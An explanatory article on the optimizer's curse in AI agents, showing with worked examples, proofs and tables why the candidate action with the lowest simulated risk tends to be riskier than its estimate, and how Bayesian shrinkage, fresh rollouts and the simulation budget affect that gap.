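# Why the action with the lowest simulated risk is riskier than it looks: the optimizer's curse in AI agents

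## What does an agent do when it picks the action with the lowest simulated risk?

The optimizer's curse is that an option chosen because it has the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. Decision analysts first described it for investments, where the project with the highest forecast return tends to return less than forecast. It can also affect an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, clicking links or editing files. Because many of these actions are hard to undo, some agents first simulate several possible actions, estimate the risk of each, and take the one with the lowest estimate, which tends to be too low.

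### One decision, step by step

Suppose an administrator asks an agent to free 40 gigabytes on a server whose disk is nearly full. The agent, which runs on a language model, writes down five commands that might do the job. Each command is a candidate, one of the K actions the agent considers at a decision (here K = 5). The harm to avoid is losing a file that someone still needs.

Before running any command, the agent passes each candidate, together with the information it has about the machine, to a world model (also called a simulator), which predicts what the command would do. For a robot, the world model might be a physics engine or a learned network. Here it is a language model that takes the command and a directory listing and describes what the disk would look like afterwards. A rollout is one simulated run of a command and its consequences. Rollouts of the same command differ because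 language models produce text with some randomness and because the agent has incomplete information about the server, such as whether an auditor still wants the logs from March. The agent therefore makes 50 rollouts for each command and counts those in which a needed file disappears. If that happens in 1 rollout of 50, the estimated risk is 2%.

The true risk is the probability of the harm if the agent actually runs the command. The agent never sees this value, so it chooses using only the "estimated risk" column in the table below. The table's numbers are invented for illustration.

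| Candidate | True risk | Estimated risk | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the package manager's download cache | 4% | 6% | +2 |
| Delete log files older than 30 days | 5% | 2% | −3 |
| Empty the temporary directory | 6% | 8% | +2 |
| Remove unused container images and volumes | 9% | 10% | +1 |
| Delete an old build folder | 12% | 10% | −2 |

The agent deletes the old logs, at an estimated risk of 2% and a true risk of 5%.

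The true risk of deleting the logs is the figure that a perfect analysis of the agent's information would give. This definition is needed because somebody either needs the logs on this particular server or does not, so it is otherwise unclear what a "true risk of 5%" means. The online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly defines an investment's true expected value as the one you would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. You can also think of the true risk as the share of servers on which the deletion would do harm, among a great many that look just like this one to the agent.

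The errors in the last column have two sources. The first is the small sample of 50 rollouts. At a true risk of 5%, sampling alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, even with a perfect world model. The second is the world model itself, which is imperfect and may misrepresent what a command does or which files matter. The noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the errors that differ from candidate to candidate, about 2 points in the table. It excludes any error that all five candidates share. For example, a world model that made every command look one point safer than it is would lower every estimate without changing their order. The true risks also vary between candidates, and their standard deviation, the true spread τ, is about 3 points here.

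An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero for a candidate fixed in advance. If the agent settled on the log deletion before simulating anything and repeated the batch of 50 rollouts thousands of times, the estimates would average the true risk of 5%, with some batches giving 2% and others 8%. But the agent chose the log deletion because this batch happened to give 2%. If the batch had given 8%, the agent would have cleared the download cache instead, and nobody would have checked the 8% estimate.

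### How current agents use simulated consequences

Most published agents of this kind score progress towards a goal where the disk example scores harm, and take the highest figure where the example takes the lowest. The selection is the same with the sign reversed. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, write the procedure out for agents that operate a browser or a desktop computer. At each step a language model proposes m candidates. The world model extends each candidate into an imagined sequence of k further steps, a reward function gives each sequence a score r, and the agent executes

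a* = arg max r(a), taken over the m candidates.

Put the estimated risk with a minus sign in place of r and this is the lowest-risk rule.

The same researchers tested how well language models predict consequences. Given a screen and an action, the models picked the true next screen from two options 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did worse when they had to write a full plan for a task without help. A judge, itself a language model, found that 50% to 65% of these plans agreed with the reference procedure, compared with 85% to 95% when the models could consult tutorials. The best of the three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current simulators. Current simulators probably still make some errors, though, and some error is enough to cause the optimizer's curse.

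*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) surveys text world models, its term for models that take a state and a candidate action and return a text description of the state that would follow. The uses it describes include three ways of checking an action before the agent takes it.

The simplest way for an agent to use a world model is as a gate. It proposes one action, the world model predicts the outcome, and the agent goes ahead only if the prediction looks good. A gate on the disk-cleaning agent might allow any command with an estimated risk under 3% and block the rest.

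A ranker simulates several candidates and picks the best. SWE-World, one system in the survey, writes imaginary test reports for several candidate software patches and picks the patch with the best report, so the real tests don't have to be run on all of them. Another, CUWM, predicts the next screen each candidate action would produce and picks the action whose screen best matches the goal. Li and colleagues classify both as "verifier" and use a separate category, "simulator", for agents that plan with a world model, such as WebDreamer, which prompts a language model to imagine the page behind each possible click. The distinction matters little here because WebDreamer also ranks candidates, scoring several imagined outcomes and taking the top one.

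The third use is a loop that produces new candidate actions until one passes. In a web agent called WAC, the world model simulates each candidate and a judge gives it a confidence score with reasons. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the model that proposes actions receives the scores and reasons and generates new candidates. According to the survey, WAC consistently did better than ranking alone on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images.

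The ranker and the loop select among estimates, while the gate has only one estimate at each decision and so can't search for a low one. The gate still filters actions, so over a thousand decisions, those it lets through will include more than their share of actions whose risk was underestimated. In the loop, the number of candidates has no natural limit, and each new round gives the simulator another chance to underestimate risk.

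It is hard to say how common this is in practice. The survey cites work in which some agents with access to a world model used it in fewer than 1% of episodes.

### Where the idea came from

The problem first got a name in the oil business. In the early 1960s, the Atlantic Refining Company won virtually everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, which left it short of money for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department, told the story to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. The company's first attempt to fix the problem overcorrected. The geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of success, the geophysicists shrank their targets, and the research department had already taken off about 30%, so the company bought nothing at the next sale.

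Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell published their analysis in 1971 as *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. They hypothesized that the highest bidder for something of uncertain value tends to be a bidder who has overvalued it. The 1975 paper *On Competitive Bidding* quotes this hypothesis and supports it with a more general model. Even if a company's estimates are right on average over all the tracts it bids on, its estimates for the tracts it wins will tend to be too high. The term "winner's curse" first appeared in the 1971 article, according to AAPG Explorer. The resulting working rule was to bid about 30% of what you think the lease is worth, more or less depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

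Thaler (1988) describes a classroom version in which a teacher fills a jar with coins and auctions it to the students. The average bid will very probably fall well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid will exceed it.

In 1974 Keith Brown published a short note on capital investment that described the same effect without rival bidders. A firm choosing among its own projects adopts those it forecasts will do well and rejects the rest, so the forecasts for the adopted projects look too optimistic afterwards, even if the firm's forecasts were fair overall. In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision yields and what the decision maker's analysis had predicted.

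The effect's present name comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which showed that anyone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment because of the selection, "not because of any inherent bias in the estimates themselves". Smith and Winkler also suspected that the effect helps explain why executives distrust their staff's analyses. The name seems to have helped the idea spread. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote an overlapping paper a year after Smith and Winkler's, reports that the later paper was cited three times in twenty years and suggests that its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", may have been to blame. By 2009, Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* included the effect as a warning about programs that choose the action with the highest estimated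 value.

The disk-cleaning agent differs from a bidder at a lease sale in two ways. Each company at the sale has its own estimate of the same tract and does not see its rivals' estimates, whereas the agent has all five of the estimates it compares. It therefore knows how many candidates it compared and how far apart their estimates are, which a bidder can only guess, and it could in principle use that knowledge to correct the winning estimate. The companies are also all estimating the same oil, so the winner learns only that its own estimate was the highest, but the agent's five commands differ in actual risk. The command with the lowest estimate ranks lowest partly by luck and partly because it is fairly safe.

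### What the claim is

Each candidate has a true risk R and an estimated risk R̂. If the estimates are unbiased, R − R̂ averages zero for any candidate fixed in advance. The claim is that R − R̂ averages more than zero for the candidate with the lowest R̂ whenever errors can change which candidate that is. This average gap is the understatement. In the disk example, the gap for one decision was 3 percentage points.

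The agent in the example chose fairly well, even though its risk estimate was wrong. The command with the lowest simulated risk had an actual risk of 5%, while picking one of the five commands at random would have carried an average risk of 7.2%. One command was slightly safer, at 4%, and the other three were riskier. The error in the estimate therefore doesn't imply that the agent should have chosen some other way.

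In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) simulated a choice among three alternatives and measured how far the chosen one fell short of its estimate and how often it was the best. They varied the distance between the true values, measured in standard deviations of the estimation error. When all three were equally good, the average shortfall was 0.85 standard deviations, and the "correct" alternative was chosen a third of the time, as expected by chance. When the true values were one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall was still 0.54, but the procedure chose the best alternative 73% of the time. When they were two standard deviations apart, the shortfall was 0.21 and the success rate was 92%.

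Underestimating the risk causes problems when someone uses the estimate itself and not just the ranking. Suppose the administrator lets the agent act alone whenever the estimated risk is below 3% and wants to approve anything above that in person. The agent estimates the risk of the log deletion at 2%, so it goes ahead without approval. The true risk is 5%, so the administrator would have wanted to review the deletion first.

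## Why is the safest-looking candidate riskier than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased?

In the disk example, the 2% estimate for the log deletion is likely to be too low, even though the simulator's estimates for each command average out to the true risk. The agent chose that command because of its low estimate, and an estimate that low is more likely to come from a batch of rollouts that happened to miss some of the harm.

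### What the choice reveals about the error

Suppose an agent must choose between two commands that each have a true risk of 6%. For each command, the simulator is equally likely to estimate 5% or 7%, independently of the other, so both estimates are unbiased. The lower estimate is 7% only when both estimates are 7%, which happens a quarter of the time, and 5% otherwise. It therefore averages 5.5%, half a percentage point below the true risk of whichever command the agent runs. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces a passage in which Smith and Winkler use the same set-up for two equally valuable options.

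If the agent settles ties with a coin toss, then over many decisions its estimate for either command averages 5.5% when it picks that command and 6.5% when it picks the other. The estimate averages 6% over all the decisions because it is unbiased, but the agent acts on it only in the half where it averages 5.5%.

This confuses people who know probability well. One reader of the blog post *The optimizer's curse* thought at first that the effect broke the rule that averaging within groups and then across the groups gives the overall average. The reader then realised that the chosen option is itself random, because it depends on the estimates. Smith and Winkler, quoted in a comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, write that "the key issue here is proper conditioning." An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true risk, but the agent has to infer the true risk from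 the estimates.

A gate, which checks one command against a threshold, has the same problem with a single estimate. If a command has a true risk of 5%, the estimate's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the gate passes anything under 3%, the gate blocks the command 84% of the time. In the other 16%, the estimate is too low by an average of 1.53 standard deviations, so it averages about 2%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the 1.53 figure for a proposed change that is harmful but measures as an improvement.

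### The proof

As before, R is a command's true risk and R̂ its estimated risk. Call the command with the lowest estimate c, for chosen, and the command with the lowest true risk s, for safest. They may or may not be the same command. Writing E for the average over many repetitions of the simulation, with the true risks held fixed,

E[R̂_c] ≤ E[R̂_s] = R_s ≤ E[R_c].

The first step holds because R̂_c is the lowest estimate, so it is never above the estimate for the safest command, s. The equality holds because the estimates are assumed to be unbiased and s is the same command in every repetition, so its estimates average to its true risk. The last step holds because no command has a lower true risk than s. Together, these steps show that the average estimate for the chosen command is at most its average true risk, so the average understatement, E[R_c − R̂_c], is zero or more.

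The proof requires only that each estimate be unbiased. The errors can have any distribution, can be larger for some commands than for others, and can be correlated.

The first half of the chain, up to R_s, is a case of Jensen's inequality. The minimum is a concave function, so the average of the minimum is at most the minimum of the averages. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies this form of the inequality to decision rules that minimise an estimated cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies the reverse inequality, which holds for the maximum, to programs that learn by taking the highest of several estimated values.

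The understatement is zero only when both halves of the chain are equalities. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) gives the exact condition for the first half. In terms of risk, E[R̂_c] equals R_s only if every command that is truly safest also has the lowest estimate, with probability one. For the second half, the agent must also be certain to pick a safest command. With one clearly safest command, these conditions mean that errors never change which command comes first. If two commands tie for safest, their estimates must also tie every time, which won't happen if they have separate errors.

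When all the commands are equally risky, the agent can't choose wrongly, yet the gap between estimated and actual risk is at its largest. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the same proof and concludes that the surprises are unpleasant on average if there is a chance of a wrong choice. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. Van Hasselt points out that Smith and Winkler's theorem leaves out the possibility of several equally good options, although their examples include it.

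### Three commands with the same true risk

Smith and Winkler's basic example has three options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Applied to risk, if three commands each have a true risk of 6% and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the lowest estimate is above 6% only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. On average, the lowest estimate is 0.85 percentage points too low.

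The table shows six such decisions, with invented numbers chosen so that their averages match the long-run averages. Six random draws would usually scatter more.

| Decision | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Agent picks | True risk minus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 7.7% | 6.5% | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 4.7% | 6.0% | B | +1.3 |
| 3 | 6.2% | 6.6% | 4.8% | C | +1.2 |
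| 4 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 7.3% | A | +1.8 |
| 5 | 7.0% | 6.5% | 6.4% | C | −0.4 |
| 6 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | C | +1.0 |
| Average | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | | +0.85 |

The estimates for each command average 6.0%, so checking the simulator one command at a time would reveal nothing wrong. But the average of the estimates the agent acts on is 5.15%. The agent overstates the risk only in decision 5, where all three estimates were too high.

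In this example, the agent loses nothing from its choice because every command carries the same 6% risk. Its only error is reporting too low a risk, and this error grows with the noise in the estimates and the number of candidates.

### When the true risks differ

Real candidates usually differ in risk, so a command can have the lowest estimate because it is actually the safest. This narrows the gap between the chosen command's estimated and true risk. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose neighbouring true values were Δ apart, measured in standard deviations of the estimation error. For risk, one command would be in the middle, another would be safer by Δ, and the third would be riskier by Δ.

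The figures they printed in 2006 were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants drew their attention to the mistake, and in February 2007 Smith and Winkler issued a corrected table. These are some of its rows, with the option of highest value turned into the command of lowest risk:

| Δ | Understatement as printed in 2006 | Corrected understatement | Agent picks the safest command |
|---|---|---|---|
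| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

If the noise is 2 percentage points, Δ = 1 could mean true risks of 4%, 6% and 8%. The chosen command is then on average about 1.1 points riskier than its estimate, whereas the 2006 figure would give 0.4 points.

Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model and don't describe it further, but the old figures match the first half of the proof. At Δ = 1, the lowest estimate averages 1.22 standard deviations below the true risk of the middle command. The safest command's true risk is 1 standard deviation below the middle command's, so the lowest estimate averages 0.22 below the safest command's true risk, which is the figure originally printed. But the agent doesn't always pick the safest command. On average, the command it picks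 is 0.32 standard deviations riskier than the safest one, and adding this to 0.22 gives the corrected 0.54.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to choose among treatments in a randomized experiment, distinguishes a "global winner's curse" (here the 0.22), "regret" (the 0.32) and a "selected winner's curse" (the 0.54). It finds that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker cares about. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, "maximization bias" usually means the equivalent of the 0.22. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that this bias falls sharply once one action is clearly better than the others. For an agent about to run a command, the relevant quantity is the 0.54, which shrinks more slowly.

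In the bottom row of the corrected table (Δ = 3), the agent picks the safest command 98% of the time, and most of the remaining average gap of 0.07 comes from the other 2%. In those decisions, it picks a command at least three standard deviations riskier than the safest one because that command's estimate happened to be too low. Someone who relies on the estimate then will badly underestimate the risk, even though the average gap is small.

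Ben-Haim's lecture notes, dated December 2019, still reproduce the page from the 2006 paper with the uncorrected figures. Those figures make the effect look negligible at separations where it remains substantial, so it is worth checking which version a source uses.

### Don't the errors cancel out?

The errors do average out over all the candidates. In the disk example, the five errors were +2, −3, +2, +1 and −2 percentage points, which add up to zero. But the agent ran only one of the five commands, and that command's error was −3. If the agent makes a thousand decisions like this, the average error over all 5,000 estimates will be close to zero. The average over the 1,000 estimates it acted on will be close to some negative figure, and more decisions would only bring it closer to that figure.

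Errors do cancel for the chosen command if the agent simulates it again. Suppose that after picking the log deletion, the agent runs another 50 rollouts of it and discards the first batch. If the only errors come from sampling, the new estimate averages the true 5% over many repetitions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this for any agent that chooses using one set of unbiased estimates and evaluates the choice using a second, independent set. The drawback is that the agent can't use the evaluation rollouts to make the choice.

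The new estimate describes the command the agent picked. If the agent might pick a command that isn't the safest, this estimate is, on average, higher than the lowest true risk among the candidates. Van Hasselt proves the equivalent result for the highest value.

New rollouts also can't remove a mistake in the world model. If the model treats logs from March as disposable when an auditor needs them, the second batch of rollouts will repeat that mistake. The second estimate then isn't independent of the first, and both will be too low for the same reason.

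### Is a careful Bayesian immune?

A Bayesian can correct for this underestimate if their prior is right. The prior here is the distribution of true risks among the commands an agent considers in situations like this one. A Bayesian would combine it with the simulator's estimates to get a posterior mean for each command, rather than accept the 2% as it stands. The posterior mean is the average true risk of all the commands that would have produced the same evidence. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by posterior means, and in *The optimizer's curse* they describe the method as "disciplined skepticism".

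This works because, for any given set of estimates, each command's posterior mean is by definition the average of its true risk. The agent's choice depends only on the estimates, so knowing which command it chose adds no information. On average, therefore, the posterior mean of the chosen command does not understate its true risk.

If the true risks and the errors both follow normal distributions, the posterior mean has a simple form:

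posterior mean = m + w(R̂ − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here m is the average true risk of such commands, τ is the spread of their true risks, and σ is the size of the noise in the estimates. In the disk example m is 7.2%, τ is about 3 points and σ is about 2, so w is about 0.69. The log deletion's estimate was 5.2 points below this average. The formula keeps 69% of that gap and removes the rest as luck, which raises the estimate from 2% to 3.6%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* uses the same kind of weight and compares it to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

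The correction would have mattered to the administrator, who wanted to sign off on any action with a risk above 3%. The corrected estimate is still below the true 5%, because posterior means are right on average but not in every case. The agent would also have needed to know m, τ and σ, which are easy to calculate here only because the example lists the true risks.

An agent that counts harmful rollouts uses only the simulations of one command and ignores how risky such commands usually are, so its estimate is not a posterior mean. Taking that estimate at face value amounts to setting w to 1, which is nearly correct if the true risks are spread so widely that the errors rarely change their order. The three commands with equal risk are the opposite extreme. Their true spread is zero, so w is zero, and the right estimate for each is 6% whatever the simulator gives.

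An agent could also ask a language model directly for the probability that a command will do harm, and the answer might reflect some background knowledge about similar commands. But these answers would work as posterior means only if they matched how often harm occurs. For example, about 2% of the commands that get an answer of 2% would have to do harm, and someone would have to check that against real outcomes.

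A wrong prior brings the problem back. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the proof's guarantee holds only if the agent's prior matches the actual distribution of true risks, because the agent calculates its posterior means from that prior. The post adds that people are unsure, so their priors will generally be too wide, and a prior that is too wide corrects too little.

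In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for online experiments at Meta, where teams tend to launch the product changes that measured best. They simulated 10,000 experiments and looked at the ones that passed a significance test. The raw estimates for these were too high on average, while posterior means based on the correct prior showed no bias at any significance threshold. The method did worse when the prior had the wrong average effect or when the true effects included more extreme values than the prior allowed for. With the most extreme true effects, the posterior means did worse than the raw estimates. This could easily happen with an agent's commands if most are nearly harmless and a few are disastrous.

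The same researchers then took 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new users or advertisers, and compared each method's estimates with the repeat's results. A standard Bayesian correction reduced the average error by about 12%, and a version that corrects extreme results less strongly reduced it by about 21%. No method could have brought the error to zero, because the repeats are noisy too, but an imperfect prior estimated from past data was clearly better than none. An agent would need a similar record of what its past commands actually did, and that record may contain few examples of rare harms.

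Even with the right prior, the agent must use all of its evidence. According to Mudd and colleagues, the posterior means need no further adjustment if a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that pass, but they do need it if the company tests one change many times and uses only the tests that passed. An agent does the latter if it keeps re-simulating the log deletion until a batch comes in under 3% and then applies the formula to that batch alone. To get a valid estimate, it would have to include the batches that failed.

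## How does the gap grow with the number of candidates and the noise?

If K candidates all have the same true risk, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest estimate is too low by σκ_K on average. The factor κ_K (kappa) is the expected maximum of K draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the minimum instead, but because the distribution is symmetric, the expected minimum is −κ_K. Smith and Winkler found an understatement of 0.85 for three equal options, which is κ_3.

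Doubling the noise therefore doubles the understatement. Doubling the number of candidates adds much less, because κ_K grows slowly.

### From two candidates to a thousand

You can work out κ_2 by hand. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. For two standard normal draws, the average is zero in the long run and the distance is about 1.13, so κ_2 is about 0.56. Larger values of K need an integral, which DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, evaluate numerically:

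κ_K = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the density of the normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the K draws could be the largest, and if the largest is at x, the other K − 1 must all fall below x.

| Candidates K | κ_K | √(2 ln K) | Excess of √(2 ln K) over κ_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 54% |
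| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 31% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |

The online article *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that one such table is enough for any standard deviation σ, because you only have to multiply κ_K by σ. With σ = 2 percentage points, the lowest simulated risk understates the true risk by an average of 3.1 points among ten equally risky candidates and 6.5 points among a thousand. A planner with ten options at each of three steps already has 1,000 plans to compare.

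Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97 to κ_K, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. One reason is that a late candidate rarely changes the result. If all the candidates are equally risky, the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest estimate. Another reason is that large errors are rare. About 1 normal draw in 6 falls more than one standard deviation below the mean, 1 in 44 more than two, 1 in 741 more than three, and 1 in roughly 31,600 more than four. Reaching each further standard deviation therefore takes a larger multiple of candidates than reaching the one before.

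Many texts replace κ_K with √(2 ln K), which is easy to remember. The lecture slides *Gaussian Extremes* (2020) derive it as an upper limit on κ_K, and the ratio of the two does approach 1 as K grows without bound. It gets there extremely slowly. The main correction to subtract from √(2 ln K) is about

(ln ln K + 1.38) / (2√(2 ln K)),

which is 0.5 at K = 10 and still 0.34 at a billion. At a million candidates, according to DasGupta and colleagues, the exact figure is 4.86 and the approximation gives 5.26. They recommend that people stop using it unless the number of draws is "fantastically large".

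The difference matters for an agent with only a few candidates. With five, correcting the winning estimate by √(2 ln K) adds 1.79σ, when the right correction is 1.16σ. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula to use instead of the table, (0.2069 ln ln K + 0.942)⁴, for K from 2 to 100 million. It is within 0.01 of the exact value for every K in the table.

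### Dividing the apparent safety into real safety and luck

Candidates usually differ in true risk. Suppose these risks follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent of them. Variances of independent quantities add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²) around m. The lowest of the K estimates falls below m by κ_K√(σ² + τ²) on average.

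The Bayesian weight w = τ²/(τ² + σ²) gives the share of this distance that is real, and the remaining share is error. Multiplying the distance by each share gives

real reduction below the average candidate = τ²κ_K / √(σ² + τ²),

understatement = σ²κ_K / √(σ² + τ²).

If τ is zero, the real reduction disappears and the understatement is σκ_K again. For a pool like the one in the disk example, with K = 5, τ = 3 and σ = 2, the average understatement is 1.3 points. The log deletion's gap of 3 points was more than twice that average.

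The effects of the number of candidates K and the noise σ are easiest to compare in one pool of possible actions, whose true risks have a mean of 20% and a spread τ of 3 percentage points. The agent draws K candidates from the pool, simulates them and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk.

| Noise σ | Candidates K | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average true risk | Understatement |
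|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15.1% | 15.6% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 13.5% | 16.7% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 9.4% | 14.7% | 5.3 |
| 6 | 10 | 9.7% | 17.9% | 8.3 |
| 6 | 100 | 3.2% | 16.6% | 13.5 |

(Each figure is rounded separately, so some differences are off by 0.1.)

At σ = 3, the noise is as large as the spread in true risk, so half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Searching 100 candidates instead of 10 lowers the winner's true risk by 2.1 points and its estimated risk by 4.1, so the gap between them grows.

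The ratio of the understatement to the real reduction is σ²/τ², which doesn't depend on the number of candidates, K. A wider search therefore increases both by the same factor, and under these assumptions it never raises the average true risk of the chosen action. This depends on every candidate having the same noise, because a search can otherwise favor the candidates whose risk the simulator predicts least accurately.

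More noise leads the agent to choose a riskier action and to underestimate its risk by more. When σ goes from 3 to 6 with ten candidates, the winner's estimated risk drops from 13.5% to 9.7%, while its true risk rises from 16.7% to 17.9%. The simulator with σ = 3 gives a similar winning estimate, 9.4%, when there are 100 candidates, but the true risks in the two cases differ by more than 3 points. An administrator can't distinguish these cases from the winning estimate alone.

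### Small noise and large noise

When σ is much smaller than τ, the square root is close to τ, so the understatement is about σ²κ_K/τ and grows with the square of σ. When σ is much larger than τ, the understatement is about σκ_K and grows in proportion to σ. In the pool with ten candidates, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 raises the understatement almost fourfold, from 0.13 to 0.49 points, while doubling it from 6 to 12 raises the understatement a little over twofold, from 8.3 to 17.9 points.

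More noise makes the estimates less accurate and makes errors more likely to change which candidate is chosen. When the simulator is accurate, both effects grow roughly in proportion to the noise σ, so the gap grows roughly with σ². When the simulator is very noisy, errors already determine nearly every choice, so more noise only makes the errors larger, and the gap grows roughly in proportion to σ.

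By the same arithmetic, halving a simulator's noise removes about three quarters of the understatement if the simulator is already good, and about half if it is poor. Halving a poor simulator's noise also improves the choice of action.

Normal distributions can't describe risks very close to zero. With σ = 6 and a thousand candidates, the formula gives an average estimate of −1.7% for the winner, but the share of harmful rollouts can't be negative. The formulas are reasonable for this pool only while the estimates stay well above zero.

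### What counts as a separate candidate

K in the formulas is the number of independent chances to get a low estimate, which can differ from the number of commands the agent wrote. A language model asked for ten ways to free disk space may give five ideas in two wordings each, such as two commands that delete the same old logs.

If the simulator gives both wordings of an idea the same estimate, K is effectively 5. In the pool with σ = 3, the winner's estimate then averages 15.1% and its true risk averages 17.5%, compared with 13.5% and 16.7% for ten different ideas.

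Duplicates widen the gap more if each gets its own rollouts, and so its own sampling error. Every idea then has two chances to get an estimate that is too low. If all the noise is sampling error, the winner's estimated risk falls to about 13.8% while its true risk stays at about 17.3%, so the understatement rises from 2.5 points to 3.5.

The agent would do better to recognise the duplicates and combine their rollouts, which halves the variance of the sampling error for each of the five ideas. The winner's estimated risk is then 15.7% and its true risk is 17.2%, an understatement of 1.4 points for the same amount of simulation.

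### Errors that all candidates share

An error that makes every candidate look 2 points safer doesn't change which one is chosen. With ten candidates and σ = 3, it lowers the winner's estimate to 11.5%, but the winner's true risk is still 16.7%. The extra 2 points are ordinary bias. They don't grow with K, and you would find them by checking any candidate fixed in advance. If the shared error instead varies between decisions and averages zero, it makes single estimates less reliable but doesn't change the average understatement.

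Shared error can inflate an estimate of σ. Suppose you test a simulator on one command in each of several situations and find that its errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. Some of that scatter may come from the situations. For instance, a directory listing that leaves out half the disk could distort every prediction made from it. If half of the error variance is shared in this way, the σ that affects the choice between candidates is 2.1. With ten candidates, the understatement is then 1.9 points instead of 3.3, and the winner's true risk is 16.2% instead of 16.7%.

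We can estimate σ² from the difference between two candidates' errors within the same decision. The error they share cancels in the difference, and half the variance of that difference is σ².

### What more rollouts can fix

Averaging n independent rollouts of a candidate divides its sampling noise by √n, so halving that noise takes four times as many. The world model's own mistakes remain, so for the part of the error that differs between candidates,

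σ² = (model error)² + (noise of one rollout)² / n.

A single rollout either ends in harm or doesn't, so at a true risk of 20% its outcome has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The sampling noise in the estimated risk is therefore 4 points with 100 rollouts and 1 point with 1,600.

Suppose the model error has a standard deviation of 2 points. With ten candidates from the pool, the simulation understates the chosen action's risk by an average of 5.7 points at 100 rollouts per candidate, 3.0 at 400 and 2.1 at 1,600. Even with unlimited rollouts, the average would be 1.7 points.

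### Splitting a fixed simulation budget

An agent with limited computing time has to choose between simulating many candidates briefly and simulating a few thoroughly. Suppose it can run 1,000 rollouts in total. The table shows what the formulas give for the same pool, with the noise of a single rollout fixed at 40 points.

| Candidates | Rollouts each | Estimate, perfect model | True risk, perfect model | Estimate, 3-point model error | True risk, 3-point model error |
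|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 18.0% | 18.5% | 17.4% | 18.9% |
| 5 | 200 | 15.2% | 17.5% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 12.3% | 17.2% | 11.0% | 17.6% |
| 20 | 50 | 8.0% | 17.4% | 6.8% | 17.6% |

With a perfect world model, about ten candidates is best, because the agent has too little to choose from with fewer and can't tell the candidates apart with more. But between 5 and 20 candidates, the true risk of the chosen action stays within 0.3 points, while its estimated risk drops from 15.2% to 8.0%. An agent tuned to minimize the estimate would keep adding candidates long after doing so had stopped making its actions safer.

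With a model error of 3 points, the best number of candidates rises to about 15. More rollouts can't remove that error, so the agent benefits more from considering extra candidates than it would with a perfect model, and less from running extra rollouts on each one. With the same split of rollouts among candidates, the chosen action's simulated risk also falls further below its true risk than it would with a perfect model.

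The figures for 20 candidates are rough because they assume a normal distribution. The lowest estimate, 8.0%, corresponds to about 4 harmful rollouts out of 50. Counts that small don't spread as far downwards as a normal distribution does, so the actual lowest estimate would be a little higher.

### A test on language models that rewrite their instructions

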